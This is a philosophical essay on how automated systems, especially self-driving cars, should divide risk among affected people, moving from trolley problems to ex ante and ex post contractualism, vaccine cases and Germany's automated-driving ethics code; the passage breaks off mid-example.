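# Distributing risk rather than choosing victims in automated decisions

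## From choosing a victim to dividing a risk

Automated systems often act when the effects on the people around them are uncertain. Their designers can still influence how likely each person is to be harmed and how severe that harm would be. The ethics of risk distribution is about how such a system should divide possible harm among the people it affects. Much of the detailed work on this question concerns self-driving cars, because their software has to express some answer in numbers, whether or not anyone intended it.

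Suppose a self-driving car is in the middle lane, with a truck on its left and a cyclist on its right. It can stay in the centre of its lane or move thirty centimetres to the right. Moving would put its passenger farther from the truck but bring the car closer to the cyclist, though it would not be certain to harm anyone. The German digitalisation research institute bidt points out that moving closer to a cyclist raises both the probability of a collision and the expected harm to the cyclist if one occurs. Ordinary choices about distance and braking therefore determine how much risk each person bears.

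Risk here means the probability of a harm multiplied by its severity. A person's expected harm is the sum of their risks from everything that might happen. A risk distribution lists the risks that one option gives to each person it affects. The figures below are invented to show the arithmetic in the lane example. Severity runs from 0 (unhurt) to 1 (dead), and the first number in each product is the number of collisions in ten million passes.

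| Position of the car | Cyclist's risk | Passenger's risk | Total expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Centre of the lane | 3 × 0.8 = 2.4 | 6 × 0.3 = 1.8 | 4.2 |
| 30 cm towards the cyclist | 4 × 0.8 = 3.2 | 3 × 0.3 = 0.9 | 4.1 |

Moving over lowers the total slightly but raises the cyclist's risk by a third. We can judge this trade ex ante or ex post. Judging it ex ante means comparing people's prospects before anyone knows the outcome. On this view, moving over raises the cyclist's chance of a collision from three in ten million to four. Judging it ex post means looking at how people fare in each possible outcome. In nearly every pass nobody gets hurt, and in a handful one person gets hurt badly.

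The car's trajectory planner, the software that repeatedly picks the path for the next few seconds, makes the choice. *Autonomous Driving Ethics* (Geisslinger, Poszler and colleagues, 2021) describes the options as a continuous area between the edges of the road, within which the planner compares candidate paths. Unlike a trolley, which stays on its track unless somebody pulls a switch, a self-driving car has no default path, so its software computes and selects a path even when the car drives straight on.

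Hardly anyone disputes that these cars should reduce deaths. *The Trolley, the Bull Bar, and Why Engineers Should Care* (Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan, 2019) starts from that agreement and quotes Germany's ethics code, under which licensing an automated system is unjustifiable unless it promises less harm than human driving. But the agreement covers only the total, and the table shows that two nearly equal totals can leave the cyclist with very different risks.

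### The trolley problem and its limits

Public debate first took up a much starker case, the trolley problem. In an interview with Computer (2021), William Widen traced the case to scenarios that Philippa Foot presented in 1967, and its name to a 1985 article by Judith Jarvis Thomson. A runaway trolley is heading for five people. A bystander can pull a switch that sends it down a side track, where it will kill one person instead. Most people think it is permissible to pull the switch but wrong to push a heavy man off a footbridge to stop the same trolley, although the same number of people die either way. In one study, about 90% approved of pulling the switch and 10% approved of pushing the man. Strictly speaking, Thomson's problem is to explain why the two judgements differ.

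A self-driving car can easily take the place of the trolley. Nyholm and Smids (2016), in *The Ethics of Accident-Algorithms for Self-Driving Cars*, imagine a truck that suddenly leaves its lane and heads for a self-driving car with five people inside. The car can avoid the truck only by swerving onto the pavement, where it will probably kill an elderly pedestrian. The Moral Machine, an online experiment, collected 40 million answers from the public to similar dilemmas.

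Geisslinger and colleagues name three differences between the trolley case and driving. First, the trolley case stipulates that the victims will die, while a real planner works with estimates, often poor ones. Hölzer (2025), in *Enter Technico*, notes that current systems cannot reliably detect a person's age, gender or social status, and cannot always tell how many people are in front of them. Second, the trolley case offers only two options, while a car can brake and steer by varying amounts. Third, some versions of the trolley case leave out how the danger arose. A car that came round a blind corner too fast and a car that met a truck on the wrong side of the road may be in the same situation a second before a crash, but most people would want to know which had happened before judging what the car did.

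The first two differences can be stated in terms of risk. If 1 stands for certain death and 0 for certain safety, leaving the switch alone gives the six people the risks (1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 0), and pulling it gives them (0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 1). The trolley problem is thus a choice between two risk distributions in which every probability is 0 or 1. Each person's prospects are therefore the same as their fate, so the ex ante and ex post standpoints cannot conflict. If the trolley had brakes and a steering wheel, a third manoeuvre, unavailable in the original case, might leave each of the five with a one-in-ten chance of dying and the one with a three-in-ten chance. The expected number of deaths would then be 0.8, lower than on either track, and nobody would have picked a victim.

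### The turn to risk management

The transport researcher Noah Goodall was early in moving the discussion away from the trolley problem. In his chapter *Machine Ethics and Automated Vehicles*, posted online in 2020 but written some years before, he argues that a vehicle must continually assess the risk to itself and to others and determine, even in simple manoeuvres, whether that risk is acceptable. Geisslinger and colleagues also credit him with an objection to cars that follow a strict ranking of rules. If the top rule is never to hit another vehicle, the car may attempt a reckless manoeuvre that has only a slim chance of avoiding a collision, when braking would have led to a slow and fairly mild one. Such rules don't account for probabilities, which are most of the information the car has.

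Nyholm and Smids point out that the person at the switch in the trolley problem is alone and has a moment to act, whereas groups of people make the morally important decisions about a self-driving car much earlier, while planning for many situations at once. The car only carries those decisions out. These planners also cannot set aside moral and legal responsibility, which the thought experiment excludes by stipulation. I think the timing matters most for risk. Someone writing software for a whole fleet is choosing a policy that will run millions of times, and at that scale a risk of three or four collisions in ten million passes means that cyclists will be hit.

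In 2018 the philosopher Johannes Himmelreich brought everyday driving to the foreground. In *On the Ethics of Self-Driving Cars*, an interview with Justice Everywhere, he calls it a mistake to treat unavoidable crashes as trolley problems. He would rather have ethicists study a car approaching a crosswalk with limited visibility, or turning left across oncoming traffic. He told general readers that such mundane situations raise the hard questions and that extreme ones are a distraction. Because the answers bind everyone in a city, he thinks people have to reach them politically, by balancing competing interests. In *Do Automated Vehicles Face Moral Dilemmas?*, Rodríguez-Alcázar, Bermejo-Luque and Molina-Pérez go further, arguing that an individual driver's priorities are a moral matter but that the trade-offs regulation builds into everyone's software are strictly political.

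By 2020 the idea had reached official advice, in *Ethics of Connected and Automated Vehicles*, written by an expert group for the European Commission (Bonnefon, Černy and colleagues, 2020). The group defines a dilemma as a critical situation in which the vehicle will inevitably harm at least one person or group and its behaviour determines which. They decline to list the right answer for each dilemma because letting a car actively decide to hit a specific individual may be ethically and legally impermissible, and because it is hard to pinpoint when ordinary risk management becomes a dilemma. They instead treat dilemmas as "a limit case of risk management" and consider the events leading up to them, which the trolley case leaves out. A car's behaviour in a dilemma is acceptable by default if the car followed the group's principles through the whole sequence of events and no reasonable earlier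 action would have prevented the situation.

The most important principle here is the group's fifth recommendation, which concerns inequalities between kinds of road user. Researchers would compare each category's share of deaths and injuries with its share of time on the road. If cyclists' share of the harm is far higher than their share of road time, regulators may require manufacturers to show how their cars reduce that ratio, for instance by slowing down near cyclists or giving them more space. The total harm to any other category must not rise above its current level. In the lane example, the recommendation would favour moving away from the cyclist, provided that car passengers as a group end up no worse off than they are today. If automation makes driving safer overall, it should be possible to shift some risk to passengers within that limit.

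This answers the question, but only coarsely, because the ratios describe whole categories of people over long periods, while a planner has to compare paths within a fraction of a second. The group says that acceptable behaviour can "organically emerge" from its principles, but it gives no formula for producing that behaviour. Geisslinger and colleagues, working in Munich, set out to write such a formula.

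### Must somebody still choose?

Norbert Paulo and Lando Kirchmair think we still have to choose victims. In a passage Hölzer quotes from their 2025 book, *Moral Dilemmas Involving Self-Driving Cars*, they write that "we the people have to decide who to save and who to kill". They know that outcomes are uncertain for real cars, but argue that a thought experiment, like a laboratory, isolates one moral issue by removing complications, such as doubt about whether an object is a human being. They conclude that it is permissible to redirect a car to avoid greater harm, but not to use a person as a means of stopping it.

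John Basl and Jeff Behrends partly defend the use of trolley cases in *Why Everyone Has It Wrong About the Ethics of Autonomous Vehicles*. They argue that being unrealistic does not by itself make these cases useless, and that a critic has to identify a difference that stops a judgement about the trolley from applying to the car. That seems right, and uncertainty is a good candidate for such a difference. Deciding whether five deaths are worse than one does not settle how to compare a small chance of killing a cyclist with a larger chance of injuring a passenger.

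Hölzer makes this point against the book, which sets probabilities aside when defending trolley cases but demands in its advice to regulators that "probabilities matter". He also questions its evidence that people want to save the greater number. Paulo and Kirchmair report that when participants in a survey by Bigman and Gray could choose equal treatment instead, 81.6% still preferred saving more lives and 17.9% chose equality. Hölzer says the study's supplementary material gives the two figures the other way round. If he has read it correctly, the book loses some of its main empirical evidence.

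Hölzer himself proposes that cars should brake by default and not swerve. He is a doctoral candidate in Hamburg and works on automated driving ethics at Mercedes-Benz, though he writes in a personal capacity. He starts from a United Nations rule for automated lane keeping, Regulation 157, which permits an evasive manoeuvre only if it is at least as safe as braking for the occupants and other road users, does not cause a collision with anyone in the car's predicted path, and does not force a vehicle in the next lane to slow down unmanageably. Meeting those conditions requires a reliable estimate of what swerving would do. People in the next lane may react unpredictably, the sensors may have missed some of them, and a car that leaves the road may roll over. Hölzer argues that until systems can manage these uncertainties, cars should brake to avoid adding new risks. Lawlor (2022), in *The Ethics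 of Automated Vehicles*, likewise concludes that automated vehicles should not swerve in such dilemmas, even if it would be permissible to divert the trolley.

Davnall's *Solving the Single-Vehicle Self-Driving Car Trolley Problem* makes an older, physical argument for the same policy. Davnall argues that the supposed dilemmas rest on a failure to appreciate vehicle dynamics, and that the car does best by making the most effective emergency stop it can. Tyres have limited grip, and grip used for turning is not available for slowing down. In a simplified calculation, a car travelling at 50 km/h that can brake at 8 metres per second squared stops in about 12 metres. If it uses 60% of its grip for steering, 80% remains for braking, because the two forces combine at right angles. After the same 12 metres, it is still moving at about 22 km/h.

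Geisslinger and colleagues point out two limits to the argument. First, it doesn't hold when the obstacles are at different distances. For example, if a pedestrian is 8 metres ahead and a barrier is 20 metres away to one side, the shortest braking distance may not give the best result. Second, they cite Patrick Lin's objection that a purely physical solution does not meet the need for an ethical decision.

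People still publicly debate which victim a car should choose. Streetsblog USA's *The False Trolley Problem at the Heart of the Autonomous Vehicle Debate* (2025) criticises an example from an engineer named Gerdes, in which a cyclist illegally treats a stop sign as a yield sign. By its account, Gerdes argued that the car would be justified in hitting the cyclist if the alternative was to swerve into a car carrying five people. Braking by default would at least make that collision less severe. But the severity depends heavily on how fast the car approached the junction, and its software set that speed before the cyclist appeared.

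The same is true of the car between the truck and the cyclist. It has no emergency to brake for, but it still needs a position in its lane. With the invented figures, one position gives a total expected harm of 4.2, of which 2.4 falls on the cyclist. Another lowers the total to 4.1 but raises the cyclist's expected harm to 3.2. Choosing between them requires a principle for weighing one person's risk against another's, and ethicists disagree about which principle to use.

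## Judging a risk before or after the outcome

Contractualism offers one such principle. It holds that an act is right if it follows from a principle that no individual could reasonably reject. The philosopher T. M. Scanlon set out the best-known version in his 1998 book *What We Owe to Each Other*. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contractualism* entry describes the test, each person may object to a principle only on their own behalf, because of what living under it would do to them. We then compare these objections, called complaints, one by one. You cannot reasonably reject a principle if every alternative would burden somebody else much more heavily than the principle burdens you. In practice, this means choosing the option whose strongest complaint is weakest.

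This procedure never adds one person's complaint to another's. Scanlon's best-known illustration is the transmitter room passage, which Bertram (2006) reproduces in *Philosophers and the World Cup*. Electrical equipment in a television station has fallen on Jones's arm. His hand is mashed, and he is getting extremely painful shocks. Rescuers can free him only by turning off the transmitter for fifteen minutes, but many people are watching a World Cup match that has an hour left. Waiting won't make his injury worse.

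Suppose the hour of shocks is 10,000 times as bad for Jones as the interruption is for one viewer. A utilitarian, who wants the greatest total welfare, would leave Jones there once the audience passed 10,000. A contractualist compares Jones with one viewer at a time, and so would rescue him however many people were watching. Scanlon expected readers to agree that we should rescue Jones at once. Bertram, posting during that year's World Cup, doubted that the example matches common moral convictions, though he may have been joking.

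The case against adding up different people's harms rests on what Rawls called the separateness of persons. In *On Ex Ante Contractualism*, Rüger (2018) quotes C. S. Lewis, who observed that if two people in a room have equally bad toothaches, we can say the room contains twice as much pain, but nobody feels that double pain.

Refusing to add up different people's complaints causes trouble when the complaints are equal. If a lifeguard can reach either a rock with five stranded swimmers or a rock with one, all six have the same complaint against being left to drown. In 1998 Scanlon used the number of people on each side to break such ties. Scanlon (2025), in *Contractualism and Intuitionism*, goes further and calls his general ban on adding across people a mistake. He now argues that someone deciding whether to reject a principle has to consider everyone else's reasons, and that those reasons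 add up for her as any one person's reasons do. The lone swimmer's reason to be saved balances that of one swimmer on the other rock, and the other four swimmers' reasons remain.

Scanlon still thinks Jones should be rescued, but for a different reason. He now thinks a stranger's brief enjoyment isn't relevant to a decision about relieving someone's great pain, so there is nothing to add up. The viewers' enjoyment does matter when the company schedules routine maintenance. He admits he has no general account of when a reason is relevant. Most of the dispute about risk assumes his older, stricter view, which compares each complaint only with the strongest one on the other side.

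### Three vaccines

Jones is already hurt when his rescuers decide, whereas a person who drives to work or approves a medicine only changes how likely it is that somebody will be hurt. Contractualists disagree about how strong a complaint someone who acts this way faces. Most of them now argue over a case from Frick (2015), *Contractualism and social risk*, in which a virus will kill a million children unless we produce one of three vaccines.

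- Vaccine 1 saves every child but permanently paralyses one of each child's legs.
- Vaccine 2 gives each child a 99.9% chance of surviving unharmed and a 0.1% chance of dying because the vaccine fails. The children's outcomes are independent of one another.
- Vaccine 3 saves 999,000 children unharmed. It is certain to fail for the other 1,000, and a known genetic trait tells us who they are.

Rüger gives full health the value 10, life with one paralysed leg 8 and death 0. The table uses these values and measures each complaint by how far a child falls short of full health. An ex ante complaint is that shortfall multiplied by its probability, while an ex post complaint is the full shortfall.

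| Vaccine | Strongest ex ante complaint | Strongest ex post complaint | Expected total welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: every child has a paralysed leg | 2 | 2 | 8 million |
| 2: each child has a 0.1% chance of dying | 0.01 | 10 | 9.99 million |
| 3: 1,000 known children die | 10 | 10 | 9.99 million |

An ex ante contractualist prefers the smallest number in the first column, and so ranks vaccine 2 first, vaccine 1 second and vaccine 3 third. An ex post contractualist picks vaccine 1 and is probably indifferent between the other two. A utilitarian uses the last column, and ranks vaccines 2 and 3 equally, ahead of vaccine 1.

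Rüger corrects how Frick describes these complaints. A child who dies under vaccine 3 would have had a paralysed leg under vaccine 1, so the child loses 8, not 10, if we choose vaccine 3. The ranking does not change, because the other children lose only 2 if we choose vaccine 1.

Vaccines 2 and 3 lead to nearly the same number of deaths. With vaccine 2 the expected number is 1,000, and the actual number would very probably fall between 900 and 1,100. The vaccines differ in what we can tell the children beforehand. In Rüger's account, Frick says that with vaccine 2 we know only that someone will die, while with vaccine 3 we know who will die. Frick objects to the ex post view because it treats the two vaccines alike.

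### The argument from a single child

Frick's main argument for vaccine 2 starts with one child. In Rüger's presentation she is called Ann, and the argument has four steps.

1. If Ann were the only child at risk, we should do whatever is best for her, judged by her expected welfare.
2. Vaccine 1 gives her 8 for certain. Vaccine 2 gives her 0.999 × 10 + 0.001 × 0 = 9.99. So we should give her vaccine 2.
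3. Each of the million children faces exactly the same outcomes and odds as Ann.
4. If an option is best for each child taken alone, we can justify it to each child when we choose for all of them.

It follows that we should choose vaccine 2. The reasoning doesn't depend on vaccines, so it supports a general rule, the ex ante Pareto principle: if one option gives every person a higher expected benefit than any other option, we should choose it. A contractualist has a special reason to like this rule, because we could tell the family of a child who died that we had done what was in that child's best interest at the time of the choice, which we couldn't say to a child who had lost the use of a leg to vaccine 1. Rüger rejects the argument but admits he finds it "very seductive".

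The result of the second step doesn't depend much on the exact value assigned to life with one paralysed leg. Vaccine 2 comes out ahead as long as that value is below 9.99. But if it is 8, vaccine 2 would be better for Ann at any risk of death below 20%. By the same reasoning, we should give a million children a vaccine that we expect to kill 190,000 of them, because each child would have an expected welfare of 8.1. Anyone who rejects this conclusion must either value life with a paralysed leg more highly or doubt the first step, which takes expected welfare as the right measure of what is best for Ann. A prioritarian, who gives more weight to benefits for people who are worse off, would tolerate a smaller risk of death even for a single child.

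The third step is true by stipulation in the example, and it includes nothing about how the children's fates are connected. If vaccine 2 had a 0.1% chance of killing all the children together, Ann's expected welfare would still be 9.99, so the argument would support vaccine 2 just as strongly.

The fourth step moves from what is good for one person to what we may impose on many. Scanlon now separates these two questions, using a rule about organ donation. Suppose it would be reasonable for me to give up the right to keep my organs in return for the right to demand one if I need it. It might be just as reasonable for you to refuse. A rule for everybody takes that choice away from one of us, so it needs a stronger justification than my own choice does. The vaccines raise the same problem, because we can produce only one. Hardly anyone would prefer a certain paralysed leg to a one-in-a-thousand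 chance of death, so the problem hardly affects Frick's own example. If the chance of death were 15%, many parents would prefer the certain paralysed leg, even though the gamble would still have the better expected value.

Ex post contractualists attack the fourth step more directly. Sophia Reibetanz argued in 1998 that if we know a principle will harm someone in a certain way, that person's complaint has its full strength even if we can't yet say who they are.

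*Ex Ante and Ex Post Contractualism* (Suikkanen, 2019) describes Frick's reply, which uses another single-child case. Clara chooses for herself between vaccines 1 and 2. She sensibly takes vaccine 2 and is unlucky, but she has no complaint about the choice. Frick asks why an unlucky child among a million, with the same odds, should have one. The ex post answer seems to be that somebody was bound to die. But that is a fact about the other children, and under contractualism people can complain only on their own behalf. Frick concludes that the ex post view adds complaints together after all, across different possible outcomes, whereas utilitarians add them across the people in one outcome.

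The ex post side can answer that involving more children only makes a complaint more certain to arise, without making it any stronger. When Clara chooses alone, there is a 99.9% chance that nobody will die from vaccine 2, but with a million children, somebody almost certainly will. So the two sides disagree about whether we have to justify ourselves to each child as they stand now or to whichever children turn out to have died. Rüger and Michael Otsuka argue the point further with cases in which the victim is already fixed but nobody knows who it is.

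Marc Fleurbaey and Alex Voorhoeve also argue against the ex ante Pareto principle in a 2013 chapter (abstract on PhilArchive). They consider policies that slightly lower everyone's expected value but greatly improve the outcome for whoever ends up worst off. Vaccine 1 is similar, although it lowers each child's expected value more than slightly.

### Lotteries that everyone would enter

Suikkanen reports that Scanlon originally rejected the ex ante view for another reason. A rule could pick a few people at random each year and force them to undergo painful, dangerous medical experiments. If the research cured enough diseases, the rule would improve everyone's prospects and nobody could reject it ex ante, but most people would still think it monstrous.

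Frick answers with what he calls a decomposition test. We divide a policy into the separate actions it requires and ask whether each action is justifiable to each person at the time someone performs it. The experiment rule fails because at some point a doctor has to operate on an unwilling person who by then has nothing to gain. Vaccine 2 passes because the injection is still the best bet for each child when a nurse gives it.

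Two ambulance cases from Frances Kamm, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, show how the test could work on the road. In the first, a city lets its ambulances speed because this saves five patients for every pedestrian it kills. In the second, the city also forbids drivers to brake for a pedestrian in the road if braking would cost the lives of five patients inside. Many people accept the first policy and reject the second. Both might improve everyone's prospects in advance, but the second requires a driver to run over a particular person who can no longer benefit from it. Aaron James, in *Contractualism's (Not So) Slippery Slope* (2012), also prefers the ex ante view, and he thinks it offers a way to distinguish good uses of aggregation in public life from bad ones.

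The test seems a reasonable repair, though it complicates the theory. An ex ante contractualist can no longer approve a policy just by looking at everyone's prospects when it starts. Software that makes a new decision many times a second goes through many stages, and a person's prospects may be quite different at each one.

The ex ante Pareto principle applies only when one option is better for everybody, which is often not the case in traffic. In the lane example, moving over is worse for the cyclist and better for the passenger. The principle therefore doesn't apply, and an ex ante contractualist has to go back to comparing complaints. Moving over adds 0.8 to the cyclist's expected harm, while staying in the centre leaves the passenger's 0.9 higher than it could be. The passenger's complaint is slightly stronger, which favours moving over. With one person on each side, comparing losses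 always gives the same answer as minimising the total.

An ex post contractualist would instead say that the car should stay where it is. Over ten million passes, moving over causes one more collision with a cyclist, with a severity of 0.8, and prevents three collisions that would have hurt a passenger, each with a severity of 0.3. On this view, the injured cyclist has a stronger complaint than any one of the injured passengers would have.

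### What the ex post view would forbid

Judged ex post, vaccine 1 is the better choice in Mass Vaccination. If we choose vaccine 2, about 1,000 children will die, and each will have lost a life worth 8. If we choose vaccine 1, no child will have lost more than 2. This comparison is between individual losses, so the result would be the same if only one child died.

That is also why many contractualists find the view hard to accept. James writes that under the ex post view "complaints of death will always carry the day". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of Bob, who lives in a large city and has benefited from driving all his life until a car kills him through nobody's fault. His early death outweighs both everything he gained from cars and the inconvenience that any other single person would suffer if the city banned them. Under the ex post view, Bob could therefore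 reject any principle that allows driving. The same goes for flying, building bridges and almost anything else that enough people do.

In 1998 Scanlon tried to avoid this problem by saying that a principle need only require reasonable precautions. James doubts that an ex post contractualist can make this claim. People who lose money or opportunities because of precautions can complain too, but none of their complaints is as strong as a complaint about dying young.

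The objection doesn't apply to every tiny risk. *Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions* (Endörfer, 2025) defends the ex post view and limits its veto to foreseeable harms, meaning those that at least one person is nearly certain to suffer. Endörfer suggests that a harm meets this condition when each of *n* people faces a risk of about 1 in *n*. That threshold is too low, because if a million people each run an independent one-in-a-million risk, the chance that at least one of them is harmed is about 63%. Raising that chance to 99% requires nearly five times the risk per person. The risk from cars in a city is well above either threshold.

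Sune Holm defended the ex post view against this objection in 2018. According to Suikkanen, part of Holm's reply is that socially useful activities also save lives and prevent other serious burdens, so banning them would create victims too. Without cars and planes, some people would die waiting for a doctor or an organ, and their complaints would be as strong as Bob's. An ex post contractualist who breaks ties between equally strong complaints by counting people could then allow the activity if it saves more people than it kills. Endörfer similarly argues that ambulances should speed if letting them speed kills one person and making them obey the speed limit kills two.

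This reply works well for ambulances and probably for road traffic as a whole. It is less convincing for particular uses of a car or plane. Flights that carry only tourists may save no lives, and missing a holiday is a much smaller complaint than dying. Somebody would also have to decide how broadly to describe the activity, since driving for fun on Sundays may save nobody even though driving in general saves lives.

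Scanlon's change of mind could offer the ex post view another solution. If many lesser reasons can together balance a weightier one, the complaints of everyone who would lose from a ban can be combined and weighed against Bob's. In Mass Vaccination, vaccine 2 spares 999,000 children a paralysed leg and kills about 1,000, so it prevents about 999 paralysed legs for each death. If that many paralysed legs can balance one death, vaccine 2 may be permissible without discounting anybody's complaint. But Scanlon says he knows of no satisfactory general account of when many lesser burdens outweigh a few greater ones. It is also unclear how much his view would then differ from utilitarianism in practice.

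According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, most contractualists, including Scanlon since 2013, now favour either the ex ante view or some mixture of the ex ante and ex post views. In *Risk, Contractualism, and Rose's "Prevention Paradox"*, John (2014) tests the ex ante view on public health choices between saving the greater number and saving those most at risk. He finds that it fits our intuitions in many of these cases but suspects that it can't fit all of them.

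### Counting both the harm and the risk

Suikkanen proposes a compromise, using James Lenman's example in which Jones plays Russian roulette on Smith. If the gun doesn't fire, Smith can still object to the danger Jones put him in. If it does fire, Smith can object both to being shot and to having been in danger. Suikkanen concludes that, after the outcome, people may complain about both the harm they suffered and the risk they had to live under. Contractualism has always allowed a single person's complaints to add up, so each person's two complaints combine into one.

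He then returns to the vaccines. Under vaccine 1, a child he calls Ben has a paralysed leg and has lived under a principle that made this certain. Under vaccine 2, a child called Stephen dies, but had lived under a risk of only one in a thousand. Although Stephen suffered the worse harm, Ben lived under the more serious risk. If living under a serious risk is a strong enough ground for complaint, Ben's combined complaint about the harm and the risk is stronger, and an ex post contractualist can choose vaccine 2.

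Suikkanen doesn't say how strong the complaint about living under a risk has to be, but we can estimate this from the earlier figures. Let *w* be the weight of living under a risk, compared with suffering the same amount of expected harm. Ben's complaint is 2 + 2*w* and Stephen's is 10 + 0.01*w*, so Ben's is stronger only if *w* is more than about 4. That seems a lot, especially since Ben's "risk" is a certainty. His paralysed leg would count once as a harm and again, with about four times the weight, as a risk.

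The weight *w* can also be set to give almost any answer. Suikkanen regards this as an advantage, because some version of his view will match the right verdicts about such cases, whatever they turn out to be. But it also means that the theory can't help us find those verdicts, since someone who didn't already know which vaccine to choose wouldn't know how to set *w*.

The compromise also doesn't justify every useful activity by itself. A weight of 4 or 5 is enough for the vaccines because a paralysed leg is already a serious harm, but a lost holiday counted five times is still trivial next to a death. For aviation, Suikkanen starts from Holm's point that bans also cause deaths, and adds that people would live under a more serious risk with the ban than without it. If that is true, the case for allowing aviation is mostly made before the risk complaint is considered.

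### Paying for the harm or for the risk

The ex ante view has looked more practical so far, but Endörfer argues that it has a serious fault, which shows up when somebody has to pay for an accident. His example, which goes back to Elizabeth Ashford and Rahul Kumar, is an Amish farmer named Jeb. Jeb never flies and gets nothing from air travel, but he lives under a flight path. A piece of a plane falls on him and he loses an arm. Ten million people live as he does, and each has a one-in-a-million chance of such an injury over a lifetime, so we should expect about ten of them to be hurt.

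Suppose that $500,000 would fully make up for the injury. The airlines could pay that sum to each injured person, or they could pay fifty cents to everyone under the flight paths and nothing more to anyone. Both schemes cost about $5 million and are worth fifty cents in advance to each person at risk. Ex ante, a person who cares only about expected money has no reason to prefer the first scheme, and would prefer the second if the airlines raised the payment to a dollar. Yet it would be callous to tell Jeb, in hospital, that he has already had his dollar. Endörfer calls this the callousness objection.

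Endörfer considers several replies, one of which is that we would still owe Jeb the ordinary help we owe anyone in trouble. He answers with a dilemma. If this help is worth as much as the $500,000, it would also remove Jeb's complaint under the ex post view. That view would then permit air travel too, and the ex ante view would lose its main advantage. If the help amounts to a ride to the emergency room, the callousness remains. The first half of the dilemma is weaker than the second, because the ex ante view could be right even if the ex post view is just as permissive.

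Another reply is that people dislike risk and would rather be insured. Endörfer says that a somewhat larger cash payment, such as $10,000, would overcome this. Paying that amount to ten million people would cost $100 billion. He argues that this cost is no objection for a contractualist, because each contributor's share may be small.

But whatever money is available is better split between cash for everyone and compensation for the injured. With a dollar a head, half the money would pay each injured person $500,000, and everyone could still have fifty cents in cash. Endörfer objects that a risk-neutral person has no reason to prefer this mixed scheme to a plain dollar. But complaints are about how people's lives go, not about expected dollars. Half a million dollars can replace the income of a farmer who has lost an arm, while an extra fifty cents does nothing noticeable for anybody. Measured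 in welfare, the mixed scheme gives everyone under the flight path better prospects at the same cost, so by the ex ante Pareto principle itself, it is better than the dollar. Raising the cash payment doesn't change this, because the larger sum could also pay for the mixed scheme.

If this is right, the ex ante view can usually explain why victims should receive compensation, but it is less good at explaining why the money is owed to Jeb in particular. On this view, he gets it because insurance was a good deal for everyone beforehand, whereas most people would say he should get it because he has lost an arm. James suggests that an ex ante contractualist might come closer to this by asking, after an accident, what efforts at compensation we can reasonably expect from then on, given what we now know. By then we know that Jeb is injured and that his prospects without help are poor.

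Under the ex post view, Endörfer concludes that an activity can go ahead if anyone it injures receives enough compensation to make up for the harm, because no strong complaint then remains. He accepts some exceptions. Nobody may fire a loaded gun at a stranger's legs and then pay for the damage, because people can reject being treated that way whatever the payment. Those who have to pay compensation can also object if the amount is large enough.

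Money can't make up for a death, however, and Endörfer accepts that the ex post view is demanding in such cases. He writes that perhaps we should not route planes over people's homes or set speed limits that are almost certain to lead to some deaths. He makes an exception for practices that prevent more deaths than they cause. An ex post contractualist could therefore accept a fleet of self-driving cars that will foreseeably kill some people if more people would die without it.

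## Unidentified victims and what the system could know

Nobody can say in advance whom such a fleet will kill, and Germany's ethics code for automated driving gives this considerable weight. A commission appointed by the federal transport ministry (BMVI) wrote the code. For unavoidable accidents, Rule 9 of its report, *Ethics Commission Automated and Connected Driving* (BMVI, 2017), bans any distinction based on personal features such as age or gender, as well as offsetting victims against one another. But it allows that "general programming to reduce the number of personal injuries may be justifiable".

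Later in its report, the commission explains how programming can reduce the number of victims without offsetting some against others, which the rule itself leaves open. It starts from a 2006 judgment of the Federal Constitutional Court on the Aviation Security Act, which would have let the air force shoot down a hijacked airliner. The court held that the state may not sacrifice innocent people to save others, because that would make them mere instruments. The commission accepts this but thinks programming a car is different, because programmers work with probabilities and don't yet know who will be injured or killed. Programming that minimises the number of victims could be justified if it reduced every road user's risk equally, since it would then have been in the interest even of the people it later sacrificed. The commission compares this to compulsory vaccination, which harms a few people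 who can't be identified beforehand.

This is close to Frick's argument for vaccine 2, but the commission wants everyone to gain equally, whereas the ex ante Pareto principle requires only that everyone gains. Software that steers towards the fewest people will protect those who walk in groups better than those who walk alone. Suppose it lowers the yearly risk of death from 10 in a million to 3 for people who usually walk with friends, and to 7 for people who usually walk alone. Taken literally, the commission's condition would rule out this software and most other programming that counts victims.

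The commission also refuses to conclude that a car may sacrifice one person to save several. It regards every killing by an autonomous vehicle as a wrong, just as a death from a faulty airbag is a wrong even if the manufacturer took every reasonable precaution and so isn't liable. It thought saving the most people might be reasonable when several are already in immediate danger, but its members could not agree and recommended further study.

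### Lost test results and opaque boxes

Rüger tests whether a victim's identity matters by changing the vaccine example. Vaccine 3 was certain to fail for 1,000 children with a known genetic trait. Vaccine 3* is the same, except that the computer system broke down after everyone was tested but before anyone saw the results. Exactly 1,000 children still have the trait and will die, but nobody can tell which ones.

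As far as anyone knows, each child's chance of dying is now one in a thousand, just as it is with vaccine 2. An ex ante contractualist who goes by what we know must therefore permit vaccine 3* while forbidding vaccine 3. Frick would similarly allow us to skip a very expensive test that could identify the children who would die, and to tell each child that there are justifiable limits on what we can spend to learn about their case.

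Rüger doesn't see how a computer failure could make a vaccine permissible, and adds another vaccine to show why. Vaccine 3** also fails for 1,000 unknown children, very probably different ones. We have no reason to prefer either, so suppose we pick 3* at random. Then somebody restores the database, and we learn the names of the children it will fail. Switching to 3** would save them but just as certainly doom 1,000 others whose names we don't have. Knowing the names doesn't seem to be a good reason to switch.

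A system that updates its plans many times a second would face this question constantly. *Assessing risky social situations* (Fleurbaey, 2010) mentions a related objection to equalising people's prospects: once a coin toss has decided who gets a prize, prospects are unequal again, so it might seem better to keep tossing. Epstein and Segal answer this by letting decisions depend on the past, so that a fair toss doesn't need repeating.

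In Rüger's second case, Glass Box Villain, a villain has put 26 hostages in glass boxes and makes you choose where he shoots. One box is made of ordinary glass, and if he shoots at it, he will kill Zeta, the woman inside. If he shoots at the other 25, their heavy glass will stop the bullets, but the splinters will permanently disfigure the people inside, lowering each person's welfare from 10 to 9.5. If you refuse to choose, he will kill everyone. Zeta would lose 10 and each of the others only 0.5, so both kinds of contractualist save Zeta.

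Now make the boxes opaque, so that nobody knows who is in the last one. Each hostage has a 1/26 chance of being there, which gives everyone the same expected welfare:

- If the villain shoots at the last box: 25/26 × 10 + 1/26 × 0 = 9.62.
- If he shoots at the other 25: 1/26 × 10 + 25/26 × 9.5 = 9.52.

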